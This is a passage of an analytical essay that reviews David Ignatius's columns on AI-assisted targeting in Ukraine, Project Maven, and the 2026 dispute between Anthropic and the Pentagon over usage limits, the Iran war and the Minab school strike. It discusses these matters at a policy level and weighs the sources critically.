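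At a demonstration in Kyiv, two Ukrainian officers and a technician showed Ignatius a digital map of the front at Bakhmut on a laptop. The software combined commercial satellite pictures of the trenches, thermal images showing where artillery was firing, and a photograph of a Russian tank, taken through a picket fence and uploaded by a Ukrainian spy. In a working command post, the officers could then use a targeting program to choose a missile, an artillery piece or an armed drone for the attack. Drones would check the result, and the damage assessment would go back into the system.

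Much of the satellite data came through a Palantir tool called MetaConstellation, which lets users see what commercial images are available for a given area, including ordinary photographs, thermal images and radar that works through cloud. Palantir estimated that about 40 commercial satellites would pass over the area around Kherson, the southern city that Ukraine had just recaptured, in 24 hours, an average of one every 36 minutes. The company normally bought from fewer than a dozen vendors but could draw on 306 satellites able to focus to 3.3 metres, and soldiers could use a tablet to request more coverage. At 3.3 metres a tank is only a few dots, and it can drive away between passes, which helps explain why the system also needed drones and people on the ground.

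There were two systems, both on the same Palantir platform. The one in Kyiv used a limited set of sensors and AI tools, partly because of secrecy rules. NATO advisers ran a much larger one at a command post outside Ukraine, where they could add highly classified intelligence. They located Russian forces and sent the positions to Ukrainian commanders. Ignatius thought this was almost certainly how Ukraine had found the Russian headquarters and supply depots it hit. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, carried much of the traffic. Its roughly 2,500 satellites in low orbit let soldiers send in intelligence and download targets quickly.

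Ukraine had built important parts of the network itself. Civilians had sent 453,000 reports through a chat system called eVorog, and a mapping system called Delta gave troops a current view of the battlefield. One officer told Ignatius that every battalion travelled with its own software developer.

Ignatius also wrote that each strike improved the predictive models, because the damage assessments became new data. Bergengruen reported the same claim but attributed it to Palantir. Neither gave a measurement, such as how much faster or more accurate Ukrainian strikes became. Without one, it is hard to separate the software's contribution from that of better artillery, good intelligence or Russian mistakes.

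### The Army's trials and Maven's monthly contest

The second column, *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening*, explains why the American military had these tools ready when Russia invaded. In 2018 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, was frustrated that he could not easily find out which units were ready to fight. The Army worked with Palantir and other companies to join its separate databases in a programme called Army Vantage. Questions about troops, skills and ammunition that once took weeks to answer now took seconds.

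Trials with combat units followed in 2020, when Major General Christopher Donahue of the 82nd Airborne Division and his superior, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, worked with Palantir and others on how to use data in the field. By the time of the invasion, Donahue led the XVIII Airborne Corps, which moved its forward headquarters to Germany. Kurilla took over Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and made it a test bed for new technology. Ignatius's account suggests that the Pentagon adopted this software partly because a few officers who liked it were promoted to commands where they could put it to use.

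Project Maven had also changed since Google left. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the government, now supervised it. A technology executive told Ignatius that companies competed to build the most accurate models for detecting weapons, and that the government chose a new set each month. The models needed constant tuning because software that finds a Russian T-72 tank in a swampy field may miss one under snowy fir trees. Ignatius called the monthly change a revolution in itself for a Pentagon used to weapons that last 30 years.

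This is good evidence for his old argument about procurement, since it shows the Pentagon buying software at roughly commercial speed. But Ignatius got the account from one unnamed executive, and he did not report how often the winning models were wrong.

### Whether Russia could win

Ignatius's "bottom line" in the first column was that, with these systems helping brave troops, Russia "probably cannot win this war". He wrote it soon after Ukraine had recaptured large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson. The forecast has held up in the narrow sense that Russia has not conquered Ukraine after more than four years. Russian missiles and drones were still hitting Kyiv in July 2026, however, and one attack killed at least 12 people, according to a report that accompanied Barone (2026), in *Ukrainian war remakes war*.

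Ignatius also described Ukraine as a David beating Goliath, and concluded that a motivated partner can win if it has the West's technology. But by February 2024, Bergengruen reported, Ukraine's counteroffensive had stalled and the war had settled into a stalemate of artillery and tanks. Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a defence conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". LaPlante was hardly neutral, since he ran the buying system that the technology firms wanted to replace, but Palantir's software had not broken the deadlock.

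The weapons that later changed the fighting most were closer to what Brose had asked for. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) names cheap, semi-autonomous drones and AI command systems as the technologies reshaping the battlefield. The columnist Michael Barone thought defenders with drones were prevailing (*Unexpected Course of Ukraine’s War Invites a Reappraisal of America’s Military Outlook*, 2026). If he was right, drones helped produce the stalemate as well as save Ukraine. Ignatius's two columns mention drones mainly for reconnaissance and checking strikes.

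Ignatius also drew a lesson for China, writing that an attack on Taiwan would now be much harder than Beijing might imagine. But the kill chain in Ukraine depended on working satellites and on a command post in territory that Russia did not attack, and both might be missing in a war over Taiwan. In 2020 Ignatius had himself endorsed Brose's warning that China would put American satellites out of action at the start of a war. Thousands of small commercial satellites may be harder to disable than a few large military ones, which would support his view, but he did not compare Ukraine with Taiwan.

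### Palantir's access, and the dispute over the firms

Ignatius disclosed that Karp had approved the demonstration, that it was staged for a visiting journalist, and that he had met a senior Palantir team in Kyiv. He also reported that Thiel supported Donald Trump, that immigration officers had used Palantir's software to help track undocumented immigrants, and that some Palantir employees had protested. He asked what might happen if such tools were used in a bad war.

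Ignatius did not explain what Palantir gained from the war. Bergengruen reported that the company gave Ukraine its software free because it was keen to show what the software could do, and that it hoped to shed its reputation as a secretive spy contractor. By early 2024 Israel's defence ministry had also signed an agreement with Palantir. Favourable coverage was part of what the company gained by giving the software away. Bergengruen also travelled to Kyiv with a Palantir employee and saw a similar demonstration, but quoted sceptical officials and Amnesty International's charge that the company tries to minimise its responsibility for human rights. Nearly everyone who vouched for the software in Ignatius's first column had a stake in it. Karp was selling it, Milley had promoted it, and Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, wanted to build a national technology industry around the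 war. Ignatius printed Karp's comparison of the software to tactical nuclear weapons without asking anyone else about it.

William Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, rejects the idea that such technology decides wars. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy* (2025), he compares it to the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's missile shield. In such cases, he argues, the technology did not work as advertised, the enemy found cheap countermeasures, or morale and local knowledge mattered more. Ignatius would accept part of this, since he held that software helps only those who are willing to fight. But Hartung also predicts that AI weapons will do no better than their predecessors, which already looks too sweeping given the use of drones in Ukraine.

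The firms' supporters answer that the established contractors have failed at the more basic task of making enough weapons. Brose told ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not* that a Tesla factory makes four to five thousand cars a week, while the defence industry considers a few hundred or a few thousand weapons a year large-scale production. Anduril therefore designs its weapons for mass production with commercial parts and methods, and Brose promised ten times the industry's usual output. He conceded that many of the older weapons America had sent to Ukraine were very useful.

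Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, doubts that the new firms can speed up weapons production by bringing more of the work in-house. The shortages that slow production are mostly of goods such as semiconductors, titanium castings and rare earths, which a company can't easily make for itself (*April 2026 Letter*). The Nightly's *Defence upstarts Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX are changing how the United States wages war* likewise says Anduril's ability to approach the older contractors' output is untested.

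Ignatius's claim in his 2020 column that robots lacked a strong lobby is already out of date. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, nine AI companies with Pentagon business increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. A former Anduril employee, Michael Obadal, is now under secretary of the Army. Fortune (2026) reported that the Army placed an $87 million order with Anduril in March 2026, the first under a new long-term contract. Palantir's Maven software has become a "program of record", which gives it continuing funds in the Pentagon's budget. The five largest traditional contractors still receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money and spend far more on influence than the newcomers.

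## Dependence on private companies: Ignatius's warnings and the disputes of 2026

Ignatius admired the companies whose software and satellites were helping Ukraine, but he worried about how much the Ukrainian army relied on them. He raised the problem in his December 2022 columns and again in a 2024 talk. In 2026 the Pentagon faced the same problem in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

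### The warnings of 2022 and 2024

Ignatius wrote that many technology executives saw Ukraine as "the good war", and he thought this obscured important questions about how far countries should depend on entrepreneurs whose views on policy could change, and what would happen if the same tools were used in a bad war or turned against the governments that had helped create them. In his second column, he also warned that an entrepreneur might decide to wage a private war, or that an authoritarian movement might take over a democratic society and use the technology to control people. He noted that the algorithms that find Russian targets are not very different from the facial recognition that helps China repress its citizens. He also warned that algorithms might eventually make decisions faster than people could, for reasons the algorithms could not explain.

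Ignatius still thought the West was lucky, in a sense, that private companies rather than state-owned ones develop most of these tools. Their enterprise is a big advantage over China and Russia, he wrote, "so long as companies and CEOs share the same democratic values" as Western governments. This condition covers an owner who stops caring about democracy, but not a dispute in which a company and a government both claim to defend democracy and disagree about what it requires. It also depends on the government's own values being democratic, although he also asked what would happen if they ceased to be.

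Ignatius's main example was Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites carried much of Ukraine's military traffic. If Musk felt underpaid, or decided that Ukraine should compromise, he could cut the connection, as he had briefly threatened to do that autumn.

Ignatius returned to the example in May 2024, when he gave the opening talk at an AI exhibition in Washington organised by Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. In the recording, Washington AI Network's *Ep. 18*, he called the role of private firms in space a "double edged sword". He said they had made launches so cheap that Starlink had about 5,000 satellites, twice as many as in late 2022. But he also imagined Musk waking up one morning tired of "forever wars", thinking of the Teslas he wanted to sell in China, and cutting off the service. Ignatius said there was a check to prevent this but didn't explain it, and he still found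 the example "all too realistic". He added that Russia considers commercial satellites legitimate targets, so an army could lose its connection even if the owner kept supporting it.

Ignatius did not suggest a solution, and joked that his host would help the government find one. Nobody in the audience asked about the problem. A question about quantum computing brought him back to his worry about algorithms. He said when he asked the designers of advanced AI whether models would keep learning so fast, or what might happen once models began to communicate with each other, they usually answered "I don't know". Another questioner asked about deepfakes, and he could hardly think of a good use for them.

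### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the kind of partner Ignatius had wanted for the Pentagon since 2016. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO responds to Trump order, Pentagon clash* that no other AI company had been as eager to work with the government and the military, and that Anthropic had been the first to put its models on classified systems. In July 2025 the company signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

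According to WBUR (2026), the company did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or in weapons that launch attacks without human oversight. In an essay that DCReport (2026) quoted, Amodei had called domestic mass surveillance by AI "illegitimate" and warned that automated weapons could increase the risk "of democratic governments turning them against their own people to seize power". Ignatius had raised much the same worry in 2022, but Amodei could act on it by refusing to supply the tools.

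Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rejected the limits. In January he complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he meant Anthropic's. The Pentagon held that it could use whatever it bought as it chose, although it said it had no current plans for either of the disputed uses. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports the best argument for this position, which came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said a single private company could not be left in charge of the American military's rules and policies. Voters cannot remove the people who run Anthropic as they can remove a government.

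Yet a company that refuses to sell something for a particular use does not make military policy if the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, treated that part of the dispute as ordinary bargaining between a buyer and a seller. But the Pentagon had no ready alternative. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, wrote that Claude was the only one of the most advanced AI systems known to be running on its classified networks. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Michael later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and that they could lose access to it.

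Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon resembles the Starlink example, except that the Pentagon was the one seeking new terms. Ignatius had imagined an owner who changes his mind in the middle of a war, whereas Anthropic was refusing to loosen its existing restrictions.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to grant unrestricted access. Otherwise, Axios reported, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it adapt Claude to military needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", Semafor's *AI at the Pentagon* reported.

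That Friday, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. A couple of hours later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover (Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) quotes both orders). Schneier pointed out that the government had previously used such designations only against foreign companies. Wildeford thought the Pentagon's principle was legitimate but its strategy for enforcing it was terrible.

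The dispute was almost the reverse of Google's in 2018, when employees wanted to stay out of war. Anthropic's own management set the limits and wanted to keep working with the military, but the government forced the company out. In 2019 Ignatius had hoped that public discussion of ethics would persuade reluctant engineers to work with the military. Anthropic was already willing, but it wanted guarantees about two uses, and the Pentagon would not give a supplier that power. Anthropic also had little leverage once its rivals agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said in an Associated Press report carried by PBS that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to allow "all lawful applications" of their models.

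### The court rulings and the search for a replacement

Anthropic sued on 9 March and called the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law.

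The rulings concern different laws, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. Officials could have punished Anthropic for what it said and still have had the power to designate it under another law.

Michael said that by September, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports they cite for that struggle date from March, so Michael's figure is better evidence of the situation in the autumn. He had good reason to play down the difficulty, and his figure doesn't measure how well the new models perform or how important the remaining tenth is. If the figure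 is right, the Pentagon took about six months to end most of its dependence on one supplier. That would be quick for defence procurement, but far too slow if a supplier withdrew during a battle.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the designation. The Washington Post reported that Claude helped select targets, according to Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*. The Pentagon was therefore relying in combat on a product from a company it had just called a danger to national security.

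The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme Google had left. Like the Palantir software Ignatius saw in Kyiv, it combines sensor data and helps officers match weapons to targets, and it can also generate targets itself. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the XVIII Airborne Corps, said that in one classified study it let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people (The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*). In Iran, AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages (CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, 2026).

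The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation that AI really drove (Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026)). Sankar was describing his own company's product, and the number of targets does not show whether hitting them achieved anything.

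Ignatius doubted that the bombing of Iran had achieved its political aims. On Washington Week with The Atlantic's *David Ignatius on the consequences of the Iran war* (2026), he called the conflict a "war of choice" and said that military power cannot force political change. The host read from his column, in which a source involved in the planning said that the United States could bomb anything but asked what would change the decisions of Iran's leaders. Ignatius said that Trump had ignored warnings from intelligence agencies and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and that Hegseth ran a "tough Pentagon" for officers who wanted to stand up to civilians. In March, in Aspen Public Radio's *David Ignatius says war on Iran won't change the country's regime* (2026), he had complained that the president lacked clear objectives.

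He did not discuss AI in either interview, or say whether this was the kind of "bad" war he had asked about in 2022. But his account bears on that question, because software that helps officers find and strike targets faster does not stop a president from starting a war without a workable aim. Sankar's company and the other suppliers had no say in the decision to go to war, and neither of Anthropic's limits would have ruled it out.

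### The school at Minab

The worst known mistake of the war was a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to an opinion article on Fox News. Nonzero cites a Reuters report that a preliminary investigation found the strike was American.

How much AI contributed at Minab is still uncertain. The White House claimed that all the targets American forces hit in Iran were legitimate military ones. The Arms Control Association says that after news media reported damage to civilian buildings, critics claimed overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian casualties. Their criticism concerns the war as a whole and does not establish AI's role at Minab.

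Software can contribute to such a strike without malfunctioning. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, a program can pass the error on to the people choosing targets, who may have too little time to catch it. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster pace put commanders under more pressure to produce targets quickly. People under pressure may also accept a machine's output without questioning it, which researchers call "automation bias". None of this proves that haste or misplaced trust caused the strike, since people made similar mistakes with old maps and lists long before AI.

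Ignatius had feared that algorithms would take control and act for reasons they could not explain. The public evidence from Minab does not show that this happened. The more immediate problem, which Owen Daniels described to Salon (2026), is that a person may oversee a system without knowing how it arrived at the choices it presents.

### Proposed remedies

Schneier and Sanders argue that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, Congress should outlaw them. They also want companies to have stronger legal protection when they bargain with the government. Laws against these uses would meet Michael's objection, because elected representatives would be setting the military's rules. They would also cover every supplier's products, whereas Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) also calls for oversight and safeguards.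 But Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, found Congress largely absent from the dispute. Laws limited to Anthropic's two concerns also would not have prevented the strike on Minab. To prevent a strike like that, Congress would need to regulate how the military checks its targets.

The Pentagon has put more effort into finding several suppliers. Contract records described in Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Having several suppliers is a sensible answer to the fear that one owner will walk away. But it does nothing about a bad war or an authoritarian government, and may make both harder to resist, because officials can turn to whichever company asks the fewest questions. Companies also have more to lose by refusing as they come to depend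 on military money. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that defence spending is already drawing technology firms away from consumers and back towards government contracts.

Weinberger and Panter (2026), in *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, ask what happens when the military depends on technology it does not own. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the AI companies, though not to give the Pentagon more freedom. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) regards them as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Public ownership would remove the private veto, and with it the risk that an entrepreneur cuts off an army or starts a private war. However, it would make Ignatius's question about authoritarian movements more pressing, since a government that turned against its own citizens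 would already own the tools, and no company could refuse it.
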